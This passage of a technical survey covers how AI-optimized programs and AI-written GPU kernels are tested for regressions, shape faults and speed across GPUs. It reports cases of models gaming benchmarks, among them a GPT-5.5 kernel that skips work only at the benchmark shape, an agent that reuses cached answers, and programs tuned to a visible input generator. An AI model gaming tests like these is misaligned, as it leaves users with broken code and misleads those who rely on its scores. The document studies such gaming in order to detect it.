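Memory use can grow unnoticed in the same way, as it does in the transaction scheduler. The original builds one schedule, choosing each next transaction from a small random sample. A replacement from AdaEvolve and GPT-5 explores many partial schedules and stores every one it has evaluated. One of its loops stops after a fixed number of failed attempts, but each success resets the counter, so the total number of attempts can be far higher than that limit.

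### Warning the model and penalizing regressions

Zhou and colleagues then tried to prevent these weaknesses in AdaEvolve with Claude Opus 4.6. They first added a warning about all four kinds of regression to the prompt. In a second experiment, they ran AIChilles on every new candidate for 100 rounds. If it found a regression, the candidate received a penalty of −100, and the language model was given the type of weakness and the input that exposed it. The penalty presumably replaced the score, since subtracting 100 would hardly matter on a task with scores in the thousands.

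The table shows the change in benchmark score compared with the original human-written program:

| Task | No protection | Warning | Weaknesses left despite the warning | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model placement | +19.9% | +10.6% | Time, quality | 0% |
| Transaction scheduling | +49.8% | +16.9% | Time, memory | +3.9% |
| Expert balancing | +11.9% | +8.7% | Time | +21.4% |
| Row reordering | +5.5% | +6.1% | Correctness | +2.9% |
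| Data transfer | −0.1% | −0.1% | Correctness | −0.1% |

(The paper rounds the first two gains down to 19% and 49%.)

The warning reduced the gain on three tasks and still left at least one weakness in every program. With the penalty, AIChilles found no weaknesses in the final programs, but the gain disappeared for model placement and nearly disappeared for transaction scheduling.

The final check used AIChilles, the same tool that had filtered the candidates, so it wasn't independent. A search that rejects programs when AIChilles finds a fault will favor programs whose faults AIChilles misses. A fairer check would use a different search method, or at least a much longer run with new starting inputs.

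### What the lost gains mean

The evolved Prism program did place models better on the benchmark workloads, and an operator whose cluster resembles the benchmark might accept a slower program to get that improvement. However, AdaEvolve couldn't find a program that kept any of the improvement and also passed the regression checks. The final score of 21.89 was identical to the old program's, so the search may have kept the old rule.

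Two explanations are plausible. The gain may have come from the same things that caused the regressions, such as extra computation and assumptions that held only on the benchmark. This fits transaction scheduling well, where the replacements searched much harder for a good order. Or the penalty may have been too strict. A candidate got −100 whether it crashed on ordinary inputs or was somewhat slower on a single strange one. If PISA's results carry over, almost any program that makes different decisions from the old one will do worse on some input. A thorough enough search would then reject every real replacement, including good ones.

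Results from other systems suggest that the choice of bad inputs matters. When Liu and colleagues removed the step that keeps RAISE's hard cases close to the training cases, the average excess on one family of item sizes rose from 2.43% to 10.23%. Karimi and colleagues improved both the worst case and the average with Robusta. They warn that "a single counter-example rarely captures the full extent of a heuristic's weaknesses". A single counterexample is roughly what the model received in the repair experiment.

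Removing regressions also doesn't have to reduce performance. In expert balancing, the gain rose from 11.9% to 21.4% with the penalty. Feedback about bad inputs may have pushed the search away from the batching shortcut toward a better method. The increase could also be luck, because Zhou and colleagues report only one score for each task and method, and evolutionary searches vary from run to run.

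A less drastic penalty would depend on how bad a regression is and how likely users are to encounter it. Crashes on valid inputs could still rule a candidate out, while a moderate slowdown on an unusual input would only lower its score. Nobody has tested this penalty on the same five tasks.

### Rare inputs, thresholds and empty searches

A search for inputs on which the new version is worse can't show how common they are, because the search is designed to find them. It could find 500 in an hour even if only one user in a million would ever encounter one. Estimating how often they occur requires a random sample of inputs from real use.

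Whether an input counts as bad also depends on the thresholds. If the limit is twice the old running time, a program that takes 1.9 times as long on every input passes. If the limit is 1.1 times, timing noise alone will make some inputs look like regressions. Suppose both versions are equally fast and each timing has 5% noise. The ratio of two timings then varies by about 7%, and the highest of 1,000 such ratios will be around 1.23. The search selects the input with the unluckiest timings, just as a large search for the fastest version selects one with lucky timings. Repeating the timing several times in fresh runs will expose most of these false alarms. Requiring a minimum absolute difference also makes sense, since it rarely matters if a nightly job takes three milliseconds instead of one.

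A difference between versions may also be intentional. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes using language models to write tests that pass on the old version of a program and fail on a proposed change. Of 22,126 generated tests, 231 did so. The researchers filtered the results and asked engineers about 41 of the changes in behavior. Eight were bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. Most of the others were intended changes or faulty tests, but dismissing one took at most a few minutes because the engineers first got a plain question about whether the new behavior was expected. A regression report for an optimized program could be just as short: "With 100 GPUs, placement now takes 40 seconds instead of 2. Is that acceptable?"

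If the search finds nothing, the program may still have weaknesses. AIChilles varies only the quantities it identified in the evaluator and the program, so it can miss an input that differs in another way. McKeeman points out that command-line options and environment variables are inputs too, and the first test with random options revealed a bug in one compiler. A search that uses the old program as its reference also can't find faults that both versions share, and it may reject inputs that the new version was meant to support but the old one couldn't handle.

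### Permanent tests and production monitoring

*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) distinguishes catching tests, which expose a bug in the current change, from hardening tests, which protect against future ones. A bad input starts as a catching test. Once someone has fixed the program, the same input passes and can stay in the test suite as a hardening test. The conversion takes a few steps:

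1. Run both versions on the input again to confirm the regression.
2. Shrink the input as far as possible while the regression remains. A developer can understand a crash with 8 experts and 20 copies more easily than one with 288 copies.
3. Write down what must hold: no crash, a valid result, or a limit on time, memory or quality relative to the old version.
4. Turn the single input into a family of similar ones.
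5. Run the family on every later candidate, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

The fourth step prevents a fix that handles only the reported case. McKeeman recommends it for ordinary bugs too, and quotes the computer scientist Tony Hoare: "You cannot fix an infinite number of bugs one at a time." For expert balancing, the family could include every number of experts from 1 to 64, with 1 to 40 copies of each expert. An agent could pass a test for 8 experts by adding a special case for 8, but it would have to repair the batching to pass every test in the family.

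Inputs for speed tests shouldn't be shrunk too far, because a slowdown that grows with input size disappears at small sizes. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) found that default tests often hide real differences in speed, and suggests enlarging the inputs until repeated runs show a statistically significant gap. A limit relative to the old version, such as "at most 1.5 times the old version's time on the same machine", stays useful longer than a fixed number of seconds, which goes out of date when the hardware is upgraded. Using a relative limit requires keeping a working copy of the old version.

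Like boundary cases, these inputs work better as pass-or-fail tests than as part of the average score. Once they guide a search, they can no longer serve as held-out cases.

Monitoring can show whether users ever send such inputs. For each known weakness, the service can log the quantities that trigger it, such as the number of GPUs or experts, and alert the operators when a request comes close to the range that causes trouble. This adds little overhead because it doesn't require running the old version.

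The service can look for unknown weaknesses by running the old version in the background on a random sample of requests and comparing its time, memory and answer quality with the new version's. If the service checks 1% of a million daily requests, it makes 10,000 comparisons a day, so a regression that affects one request in 1,000 would show up about ten times a day. A regression that affects one request in a million would show up about once every 100 days, and a targeted search is much more likely to find it before release.

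## Checking AI-written GPU kernels on other shapes, number formats and machines

The best-known benchmarks for AI-written GPU kernels run each kernel on one shape, in one number format and on one machine. A kernel can pass and still return wrong results or run slowly on other shapes.

### How KernelBench scores a kernel

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. A language model reads the PyTorch code and writes a kernel that should compute the same thing faster. The main score, fast_p, is the percentage of kernels that are correct and more than p times as fast as the PyTorch version.

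To check correctness, the evaluator runs both versions on the same random inputs and compares their outputs. The UK AI Security Institute's *KernelBench*, a version for the institute's own testing software, uses five random inputs by default, and the kernel must pass on all of them. The inputs differ in their values but have the same shape. Each output y′ has to be close to the PyTorch output y:

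|y′ − y| ≤ a + r · |y|.

KernelBench sets the tolerances a and r both to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026, *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*). Some tolerance is necessary because computers round results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum.

The fixed term a is too large when the correct outputs are tiny. One task applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers, turning each row into positive fractions that add up to 1. The average output is about 0.0000025, so a kernel that returns only zeros easily passes the 16-bit check. Agarwal and colleagues found that an all-zero output passes four of the first 60 tasks in 16-bit arithmetic and two in 32-bit.

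They found the problem in their own results. One kernel applied softmax separately to each block of 1,024 numbers in a row, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. It passed with a 1.74x speedup, and they considered it their best result for two days. Another kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a 283x speedup.

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) left out tasks whose outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01, and tasks whose outputs hardly depend on the random inputs. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, enlarged many inputs because dozens of tasks finished within microseconds, and the time needed to launch a kernel hid the difference between good and bad code. Larger inputs improve the timing but can weaken the correctness check, because a longer row makes each softmax output smaller.

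### How a wrong kernel passes at one shape

Kernels written in Triton, a programming language for GPUs, process data in blocks whose lengths are powers of two. If a row is shorter than its block, the kernel has to mask the spare positions and fill them with a value that doesn't affect the result. For softmax, which sums e^x over the block, that value is −∞, because e^(−∞) = 0. If the kernel fills the spare positions with 0 instead, each one adds e^0 = 1 to the sum.

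Take a row that contains only zeros, so that every output should be 1 divided by the row's width:

| Row width | Block length | Spare positions | Correct output | Faulty output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 0 | 0.0039 | 0.0039 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.3333 | 0.2500 |
| 1,025 | 2,048 | 1,023 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |

At a width of 256, the row fills its block and the faulty kernel gives correct outputs, so no number of random inputs of that width would expose the mistake. At a width of 3, every output is 25% too low. At 1,025, the outputs are half what they should be, but the error is only 0.0005, which is within the 16-bit tolerance. To catch the mistake, a test therefore needs a width that doesn't fill the block and a tolerance smaller than the resulting error.

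*KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this mistake in a kernel written by GEAK, an AI agent system. The kernel was supposed to average e^x over an array, but it filled the spare positions with 0 before taking the exponential, so each of them added 1 to the total.

A kernel can also depend on the test shape through a fixed loop length. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows one that GPT-5.5 wrote for a task with 64 channels (the values that a network stores for each position in an image). Its last step takes the logarithm of the sum of the channels' exponentials. The loop that computes the sum stops early if there are fewer than 64 channels but never goes past 64, so with 128 channels it ignores the second half. If all 128 values are equal, the result is too low by ln 2, or about 0.69.

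### Generated shapes and number formats

*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, June 2026) tested whether varied inputs expose faults like these. Each kernel comes with a description of its dimensions and which inputs share them. For example, the two matrices in a multiplication share one dimension. Sarkar's tool draws each dimension from a short list of ordinary and boundary sizes, such as 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025. It then compares the kernel's output with a reference calculated in 64-bit arithmetic and rounded to the format under test.

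The tool ran each kernel on 30 cases in 32-bit arithmetic and 30 in fp16, a 16-bit format. The format matters because the largest number fp16 can hold is 65,504. A kernel that calculates e^12, about 163,000, works in 32-bit arithmetic but gets infinity in fp16.

Sarkar assembled 24 kernels, 15 correct and nine with deliberate faults, such as a missing square root or a loop that overwrites its running total instead of adding to it. The tool flagged all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. Sarkar then added a correct and a faulty version of an attention kernel and ran all 26 on five types of Nvidia GPU, from the RTX 3060 to the H100. On every GPU, the tool caught all 10 faulty kernels and passed all 16 correct ones.

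Boundary sizes were essential for detecting the softmax fault. The kernel with this fault failed 13 of 30 randomly drawn cases and 6 of 10 cases that used only boundary sizes, but none of the 10 that used only ordinary sizes.

Sarkar chose the faults to imitate documented mistakes by language models, so the perfect score doesn't measure how often AI-written kernels are wrong or how many unfamiliar faults the tool would miss. The paper also probably exaggerates how easily its faults would pass existing benchmarks. It reports that all nine pass a fixed-shape check, but one leaves a factor of 0.5 out of GELU, a function used in neural networks, which doubles every output. For an input of 1, the kernel returns 1.68 instead of 0.84, which KernelBench's tolerance would reject. The softmax fault is a more convincing example, and so is a leaky ReLU kernel that multiplies negative numbers by the wrong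 constant, because a test with only positive inputs can't detect it.

*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) classified 683 failures in kernels written by six AI systems. In 257 of them, the kernel ran and returned an array of the right shape with wrong values. In another 365, the kernel didn't compile for the shape being tested. GPT-5.5's kernels compiled for every shape, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's for 81% and GLM-5.1's for 61%. Because the 257 and 365 are counted only among failures, they don't show how often kernels fail and can't provide the rate missing from Sarkar's study.

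Some evidence suggests that 16-bit kernels are harder to get right than 32-bit ones. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for new kernels in bf16, a 16-bit format with a wider range than fp16 but less precision. It solved 84.5% of tasks that chain several operations, compared with 99% in 32-bit arithmetic, even though the bf16 tolerance was ten times looser. Sarkar's tests don't cover bf16 because they substituted fp16 for it.

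### Different values at the test shape

Testing a kernel only on new shapes can miss faults that appear only at the original shape. One KernelBench task is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The benchmark draws its inputs from between 0 and 1, so a correct kernel returns them unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returns the input without doing any work if it measures 4,096×393,216, the benchmark's shape, and runs a proper ReLU kernel for any other shape. It scored a speedup of 374 times and would have passed a test that used only new shapes.

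Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the shape and change the values. They run each kernel on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, multiplied by 0.01, and with their signs reversed. The negative numbers expose the ReLU shortcut. On 14% of the 250 tasks, at least one of the seven models they tested wrote a kernel that passed the standard check but failed one of these added checks.

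Keeping the shape fixed can hide other faults. One kernel by Kimi K2.6 averages a loss over 32,768×32,768 predictions. Each column has its own label, 1 or −1, but the kernel applies the labels to rows instead. With a billion random predictions, the kernel's average is almost identical to the correct one, so it passes all four tests. A 2×2 input can reveal the mistake. If the predictions are 0.9 and 0.9 in the first row and 0.1 and 0.1 in the second, and the labels are 1 and −1, the correct loss is 1.0 but the kernel returns 0.6.

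### When is it fair to test other shapes?

Zhang and colleagues don't test other shapes because they consider specialization a normal way to make a kernel fast. They say such tests "would measure robustness to shape changes rather than optimization quality". When the number of channels is fixed at 64, the compiler can fully unroll the loop and keep the intermediate values in registers. The 64-channel kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. They expect a version with a variable loop length to lose much of that advantage, but they give no timing for it.

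This argument works for dimensions that never change, such as the number of channels, which is usually fixed once a network has been trained. But the number of requests processed together (the batch size) and the length of each text can change from moment to moment, so a kernel that works for only one batch size is of little use to a service that handles many.

Zhang and colleagues encountered the same disagreement when they asked two language models to look for cheating in 453 fast kernels that had passed all the tests. Both models flagged six kernels, including the 64-channel one and one that adds up only 128 terms although its network has a default size of 512. The researchers overruled them on these two, calling the kernels legitimate specialization. But the judges and the kernel writers had been given different rules. The judges were told to consider whether a kernel was correct for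 arbitrary inputs, "not just the specific shapes" in the test, while the prompt for writing the kernels included the exact shapes.

The correct behavior in such cases depends on the kernel's *contract*, a written statement of the shapes, number formats, value ranges, memory layouts and machines it supports. If the contract allows only 64 channels, a test with 128 should check that the kernel rejects the input or passes it to a general routine. GPT-5.5's kernel does neither and returns a wrong answer. A one-line check before the launch would fix this, and the loop could keep its fixed length and speed. If the contract allows any number of channels, the kernel has a bug.

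The contract also separates wrong answers from lost speed:

| Result at a new shape | Shape inside the contract | Shape outside the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Reject the kernel | Reject it until a check blocks the shape |
| Correct but slow | Weigh the loss by how often the shape occurs | No fault |
| Clear error message | Reject the kernel | Correct behavior |

### The same tile sizes for every shape

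A kernel can be correct for every shape and still have settings that suit only some of them. Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (*Prior Knowledge or Search?*, May 2026) asked two language models for kernels at ten input sizes. The three tasks were softmax, matrix multiplication and a convolution combined with several other steps. Some prompts also told the models to optimize for the stated size.

This instruction made no measurable difference. The models kept choosing the same few settings whatever the size, and the share of correct kernels hardly changed. For matrix multiplication, the paper reports that three values cover up to 78% of the kernels, but that figure may be too high. A more detailed table shows that a tile size of 32 appears in 25.5% to 27.5% of kernels for each of the three dimensions. Adding the three shares gives roughly 78%, but it counts a kernel with 32×32×32 tiles three times.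 The repetition is clearer for the combined convolution, where about 80% of the kernels used 256 threads per block.

To find out what these habits cost, Redko and colleagues kept the code fixed and searched for the best settings at each size:

| Kernel and input size | Usual setting | Time compared with the best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, 256×4,096 | 256 threads | 1.00× |
| Softmax, 1,024×16,384 | 256 threads | 1.76× |
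| Matrix multiplication, 32×32×32 | 32×32×32 tiles | 1.03× |
| Matrix multiplication, 1,024×1,024×1,024 | 32×32×32 tiles | 1.66× |
| Matrix multiplication, 4,096×2,048×4,096 | 32×32×32 tiles | 1.68× |
| Combined convolution, largest size | 256 threads | 1.01× |

The usual settings were close to the best on small inputs, but on some large inputs they reached only 57% to 60% of the best speed. Testing the matrix-multiplication kernel only at 32×32×32 would have shown a 3% loss.

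Agarwal and colleagues found much less room for improvement. They tried 12 tile settings on each of nine AI-written kernels, and for seven kernels the original setting was the best or within 2% of it. They may have found smaller gains because they tried few settings or because their kernels and shapes were different.

The loss is hard to predict, so it makes sense to try several settings on each important shape. An ordinary tuning program can do this. Redko and colleagues gave a standard tuning program and a language model 50 trials each on 18 softmax and matrix-multiplication workloads, and the tuning program found the faster setting on 14 of them.

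### Speed on six GPUs

Wang and colleagues tested kernels from five AI systems on 176 tasks and six types of Nvidia GPU. For each correct kernel, they measured the speedup over PyTorch on every GPU and divided the highest by the lowest. The median ratio was 2.15 and the largest was 21.4. On the A100, 18% of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch, compared with 76% on the L20. A team that tested only on an A100 could easily have accepted kernels that were slower than PyTorch on an L20.

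The worst case of 21.4 is not typical, and some of the variation comes from PyTorch's own kernels, which also suit some GPUs better than others. The ratio can therefore change even if the new kernel uses every GPU equally well. The study also didn't retune the kernels for each GPU, so it can't show how much speed tuning would recover. The speedup over PyTorch is still the right number for deciding whether to replace PyTorch's kernel, but it has to be measured on each type of GPU.

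The number format can also decide whether a kernel is worth using. On one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.5 combined the four steps that follow a matrix multiplication into one. The kernel ran at 0.21 times PyTorch's speed with 32-bit numbers but at 1.70 times in bf16. The researchers explain that the multiplication takes half as long in bf16, so the time saved on the other steps is a larger share of the total. This can explain a bigger speedup in bf16, but not why the 32-bit version took almost five times as long as PyTorch.

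Their 32-bit results depend heavily on which PyTorch baseline they use. Recent Nvidia GPUs have a mode called TF32, which makes 32-bit matrix multiplication faster but slightly less accurate, and one line of code turns it on. GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed with TF32 off and only the standard correctness check, but 0.88 times with TF32 on and the extra tests.

### From separate kernels to complete models

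A kernel can pass its own tests and fail inside a larger program. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had five AI agents write replacements for kernels used in 11 complete AI models, including language, image and protein models. When tested separately, the correct kernels from four of the agents ran on average 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as the existing ones, depending on the agent and the type of kernel. Inside the complete models, the average speedup was at most 1.25 times after the researchers removed kernels that caused failures.

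Each agent produced two sets of kernels, which gave 110 combinations of kernel set and model. Only 22 (20%) ran correctly without changes. Of the failures whose cause the researchers could identify, 86% were either compiler conflicts or crashes on shapes that the separate tests had never included. Other kernels passed every separate test but made an image model produce pictures containing only texture.

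These crashes happened even though the separate tests used shapes recorded from the same models. The recordings contained about 87,700 distinct cases, but the tests used at most five per kernel, including the smallest, the median and the largest. That is a sensible way to choose five shapes, but it wasn't enough to prevent the crashes.

However, 20% is the success rate for whole sets of kernels, and one bad kernel makes a set fail. If a model used 20 new kernels and each had an independent 8% chance of failing, only 19% of the sets would work. The kernels can also interfere with one another. Of 71 large kernels that had beaten the existing versions, 26 gave wrong results when the same agent's smaller kernels ran inside them. The agents produced 80 successful large kernels when they built them on the finished small ones, compared with 45 when they wrote them separately.

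Nor does the drop from 6.6 to 1.25 mean that the kernels became slower inside the models. If a kernel accounts for a share s of the running time and becomes σ times as fast, the program saves

s · (1 − 1/σ)

of its total time. With s = 0.1 and σ = 6.6, it saves 8.5% and runs about 1.09 times as fast. When Agarwal and colleagues profiled seven workloads, they found that the kernels worth rewriting took up between 8.9% and 58.2% of the running time. Language models were at the bottom of this range because they spend most of their time in routines that experts have already optimized.

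The agents also ranked differently when their kernels ran inside complete models. Claude Code matched or beat another agent, KDA, when kernels were tested separately. But after failing kernels were removed, KDA's kernels worked in all 11 models and Claude Code's in only six or seven, depending on the set. KDA uses the same Claude model and adds a planning and review process, so an agent can write kernels that work in complete models without a better language model.

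### Optimizations that worked on another machine

*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best evidence that AI-written optimizations carry over. For each of the benchmark's 722 tasks, the evaluator draws sizes from a stated range and fills the arrays with values from several distributions. An agent can ask for its program's speedup on one hidden set of inputs, but the final grade comes from another. A program must be correct on every graded input, and its score combines speedups at several sizes.

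The evaluator allows a larger error for longer sums because random rounding errors in a sum of ℓ terms grow roughly in proportion to √ℓ. A second check limits the error of the output as a whole, since many small errors could each pass the first check.

Budanaz and colleagues then took programs that agents had written for an AMD MI300A, which combines a CPU and a GPU, and ran them on an Nvidia GH200. The programs came from the benchmark's loop-optimization tasks. The researchers skipped those that contained instructions specific to the first machine. The fourth column of the table counts these skipped programs as failures:

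| Language | Skipped | Correct among the rest | Correct among all | Rank correlation of speedups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, on the CPU | 29% | 99% | 70% | 0.96 |
| Fortran, on the CPU | 0% | 93% | 93% | 0.92 |
| HIP, on the GPU | 25% | 95% | 71% | 0.84 |
| Triton, on the GPU | 4% | 98% | 94% | 0.95 |

Between 93% and 99% of the programs without machine-specific code were still correct on the second machine, and the tasks with the largest speedups on the first machine mostly had the largest there too. The average speedup over the baseline increased in all four languages, by a factor of 1.09 for Triton and 1.61 for C. The C programs used the GH200's 72 CPU cores better than the baseline did. This is a strong result because the two machines have different CPUs, and their GPUs come from different manufacturers.

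A ranking can stay stable even if the programs lose speed, and the study doesn't compare them with the best possible programs for the GH200. It also measures the GPU programs' speedups against a CPU baseline, so tasks that suit GPUs would probably rank high on any GPU. The result is therefore compatible with the large differences in KernelBenchX, which compared each kernel with PyTorch on the same GPU.

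The hidden inputs may have helped by keeping narrow solutions from scoring well. When the researchers used the same inputs every time, one agent's program saved and reused its previous answer, scoring a 5,309x speedup, compared with 20x on fresh inputs.

Testing on fresh inputs does not prevent overfitting if the agent can read the program that generates them. In one task, a program had to find the first match in an array, and the visible generator always put the only match in the same part of the array. Twelve submitted programs searched that part first. They were correct on every input that generator could produce, but failed when the hidden generator added an earlier match.

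### Checklist for accepting a kernel

1. Write the contract. List the fixed dimensions, the range of each variable one, the number formats, memory layouts, value ranges, GPU types and software versions.
2. Call the kernel just outside each limit. It should refuse the input or hand it to a general routine.
3. Test correctness at the shape used in the search and at many others inside the contract, including sizes just above and below a full block. Repeat this in every supported format.
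4. At each of several shapes, change the values too. Use negative, very small and large numbers, and a few extreme values among ordinary ones. Keep these inputs and their generator hidden from the agent.
5. Compare the output with a 64-bit reference relative to the size of the correct values. For 16-bit kernels, Agarwal and colleagues require ‖y′ − y‖ / ‖y‖ to be below 0.02, where ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared outputs. They also require the largest single error to be below 5% of the largest correct value. An all-zero output has a relative error of 1 and fails, unless zeros are the correct answer, in which case the formula divides by zero and the case needs a separate check.
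6. Check facts that must hold, such as softmax rows adding up to 1. Fill the output array with invalid values before each run, so that any part the kernel doesn't write stands out.
7. Test the test. Give it an all-zero output and a kernel with a known masking fault, and make sure that it rejects both.
8. Time the kernel on every important shape and GPU type against the fastest version already available, with TF32 on if users will have it on. Look at the lowest speedup as well as the average, and record peak memory use.
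9. If the kernel is slow on an important shape, let an ordinary tuner try other tile and thread settings before rejecting the code.
10. Run the complete program on real requests with all the other new kernels switched on. Compare its outputs, total time and memory use with those of the old version.
11. Save every failing input with its random seed, and run it again whenever the kernel, compiler or GPU changes.

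## Shipping several versions with a safe fallback

When no single version does well on every case, a developer can ship the best compromise, retune the code for each new setting, or ship several versions and pick one at each call, which is called multi-versioning.

The compromise, candidate B, is the easiest to maintain. In the earlier table with invented numbers, it averaged 0.87 of the best speed. Candidates A and C together would average 1.00 if the program always picked the right one and 0.34 if it always picked the wrong one, so the pair is faster on average than B only if the program picks wrongly less than about 20% of the time.

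Retuning makes sense when one setting lasts for a long time, as in a simulation that multiplies matrices of the same size for weeks. It rarely works when sizes change from call to call, because compiling a GPU kernel takes much longer than running it. Hochgraf and Pai, who measured the slow CLBlast default on the Mali phone GPU, timed both steps for CLBlast's matrix-multiplication kernel:

| GPU | Median running time | Median compile time | Ratio |
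|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Quadro P5000 | 0.89 ms | 792 ms | 894 |
| AMD RX Vega 64 | 1.92 ms | 266 ms | 139 |
| Intel HD500 | 39.5 ms | 736 ms | 19 |
| Intel Iris Pro | 19.5 ms | 201 ms | 10 |
| ARM Mali-G71 | 95.0 ms | 683 ms | 7 |

On the Quadro, a kernel that runs twice as fast saves about 0.45 milliseconds per call, so it takes about 1,800 calls to make up for compiling it once. A search that compiles 100 candidates needs 100 times as many calls.

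Compiling every version in advance isn't practical either. One compiled kernel takes only 7 to 22 kilobytes, but some GPUs allow more than a million settings, and compiling a kernel for each would take over nine days and gigabytes of storage. Ten kernels fit in less than a quarter of a megabyte, so the difficulty is choosing which ten to include.

### Choosing a set of versions

Nvidia's matrix library cuBLAS has 24 preselected multiplication kernels. Hochgraf and Pai wanted to automate this kind of selection. For a set S of versions and a case e (a GPU and a matrix shape), they calculate

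slowdown(S, e) = time of the fastest version in S on e / best known time on e.

The score of S is the geometric mean of its slowdowns over all cases, and lower is better. (The paper's formula takes the slowest version, apparently by mistake, since the text describes the fastest.) The score favors versions that complement each other, so a version with a poor average can still be worth including if it is fast where the others are slow.

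Each matrix dimension was 256, 512, 1024 or 4096, which gives 64 shapes. Some runs timed out, so each of the five GPUs had between 44 and 64 usable shapes and between 1,207 and 1,343 versions. Collecting the timings took from 17 hours to over a week per GPU.

Even with all the timings in a table, finding the best set takes a long search. To choose three of 1,343 versions for ten shapes, Hochgraf and Pai count 24 billion combinations of versions and shape. Ignoring the order of the three versions still leaves 4 billion. They compared three shortcuts:

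- **Search:** OpenTuner, a general-purpose tuning program, tries many sets and keeps the best one.
- **Clustering:** Each case becomes a list of how well every version performs on it. The k-means algorithm groups cases with similar lists, and the version that does best at each group's center joins the set.
- **Decision tree:** A tree divides the cases into as many groups as there are versions to ship, and each group contributes its best version.

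Clustering and the decision tree finished in under a second. On the Iris Pro, the search took up to several hundred seconds but found better sets of four and ten versions. Search and clustering performed similarly overall, although their results on individual shapes differed by a factor of up to nearly three. The sets from the search never did worse than CLBlast's own settings, while those from clustering sometimes did. A developer chooses the set only once, before release, so a few extra minutes of searching seem worthwhile.

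When Hochgraf and Pai tuned for each GPU separately, even a single version beat CLBlast's default on four of the five GPUs, because it was tuned on many shapes instead of one. With ten versions per GPU, the average slowdown was at most 1.1 on all five. When all the GPUs shared the same ten versions, it was at most 1.2 on four of them.

A single version shared by all five GPUs did badly on the HD500. Because the HD500 was missing some shapes, it supplied only 15% of the results in the score, compared with 22% for the Vega. Giving every GPU the same total weight would be an easy fix.

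The figure of 1.1 is somewhat optimistic because the versions were chosen and judged on the same timings. It also depends on the program always running the fastest version in the set.

### New GPUs

CLBlast's users have uploaded tuning results from many GPUs, and 71 of them had usable data. Hochgraf and Pai chose versions from these results and tested them on their own five GPUs:

| Versions chosen from | Measure on the five test GPUs | 5 versions | 15 versions |
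|---|---|---|---|
| 5 other GPUs | Cases with a slowdown of at most 1.25 | About 20% | About 20% |
| 71 other GPUs | Cases with a slowdown of at most 1.25 | 50% | 64% |
| 71 other GPUs | Overall slowdown | 1.57 | 1.33 |
| The test GPUs themselves | Overall slowdown | 1.23 | 1.09 |

Shipping 15 versions instead of five helped considerably when the versions were chosen using data from 71 GPUs, but hardly at all with data from only five. The 15 versions chosen using data from 71 GPUs did slightly better than CLBlast's usual method of tuning one version on each test GPU. A library could therefore match the speed of ordinary autotuning on a new GPU without being tuned for it.

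The uploaded results covered only one shape per GPU, while the test used up to 64, so the rise in slowdown from 1.09 to 1.33 reflects both new shapes and new GPUs. The experiment can't separate their effects.

### Picking a version at each call

Hochgraf and Pai acknowledge that their method doesn't show which version to use for a shape nobody has timed, because the chosen sets follow no known pattern. A complete system also needs a *selector*, a rule that picks a version from properties of the input.

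ISAAC, the system in *Input-Aware Auto-Tuning of Compute-Bound HPC Kernels*, was an early attempt to learn such a rule. It trains a neural network to predict a kernel's speed from six properties of the input, such as its dimensions, and ten settings of the kernel. The network uses the logarithms of these values because speed depends largely on products and ratios, which logarithms turn into sums and differences that are easier to learn. When a user supplies an input, ISAAC predicts the kernel's speed for every combination of settings and picks the fastest. It can also time the 100 most promising combinations on the GPU to correct for prediction errors.

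ISAAC was up to three times as fast as cuBLAS on matrix multiplication. The comparison revealed two weaknesses in cuBLAS. For a result with only 32 columns, its narrowest tile was 64 columns wide, so half of each tile was wasted, and no selector could have avoided this. On some other shapes, cuBLAS had a good kernel, but its rules picked one that was more than ten times slower. A developer can distinguish these problems by timing every shipped version on a slow case, because if one of them is fast, the problem is in the selector.

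ISAAC's main drawback is that a prediction can take a few seconds. That is acceptable if the program saves the answer and reuses it thousands of times, but not if the next request has a different size.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WaveTune*, reduced this time to 5 or 6 microseconds by using a simple formula. The rounds in which a GPU processes tiles are also called waves. For a given tile shape and number of waves, WaveTune estimates the running time as

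T = α·G·L + β·G + γ·L + δ,

where G is the number of tiles in the output and L is the number of steps needed to compute each tile. It fits the four coefficients to measurements before release and stores them in a table. At each call, it computes T for every tile shape and picks the lowest. The remaining settings come from the nearest measured case.

For inputs larger than any it has measured, WaveTune uses coefficients fitted to the last ten measured waves, because running time grows almost linearly when there are many waves.

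The table shows average speedups over the kernels' built-in rules on five types of GPU. Two of the columns show general-purpose learned selectors:

| Kernel | WaveTune | Boosted trees | Decision tree | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.83 | 1.02 | 1.37 | 2.00 |
| Grouped matrix multiplication | 1.27 | 1.11 | 0.87 | 1.46 |
| Ordinary matrix multiplication | 1.04 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 1.07 |

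On ordinary matrix multiplication, a perfect selector could have gained only 7%, but the decision tree lost 38%. The built-in rules should therefore remain as a fallback until the new selector has beaten them on held-out inputs.

Some of the shortfall on grouped multiplication arises because the program has to choose a version of the kernel before it knows how much text each expert in a mixture-of-experts model will receive. WaveTune assumes that every expert will receive the same amount.

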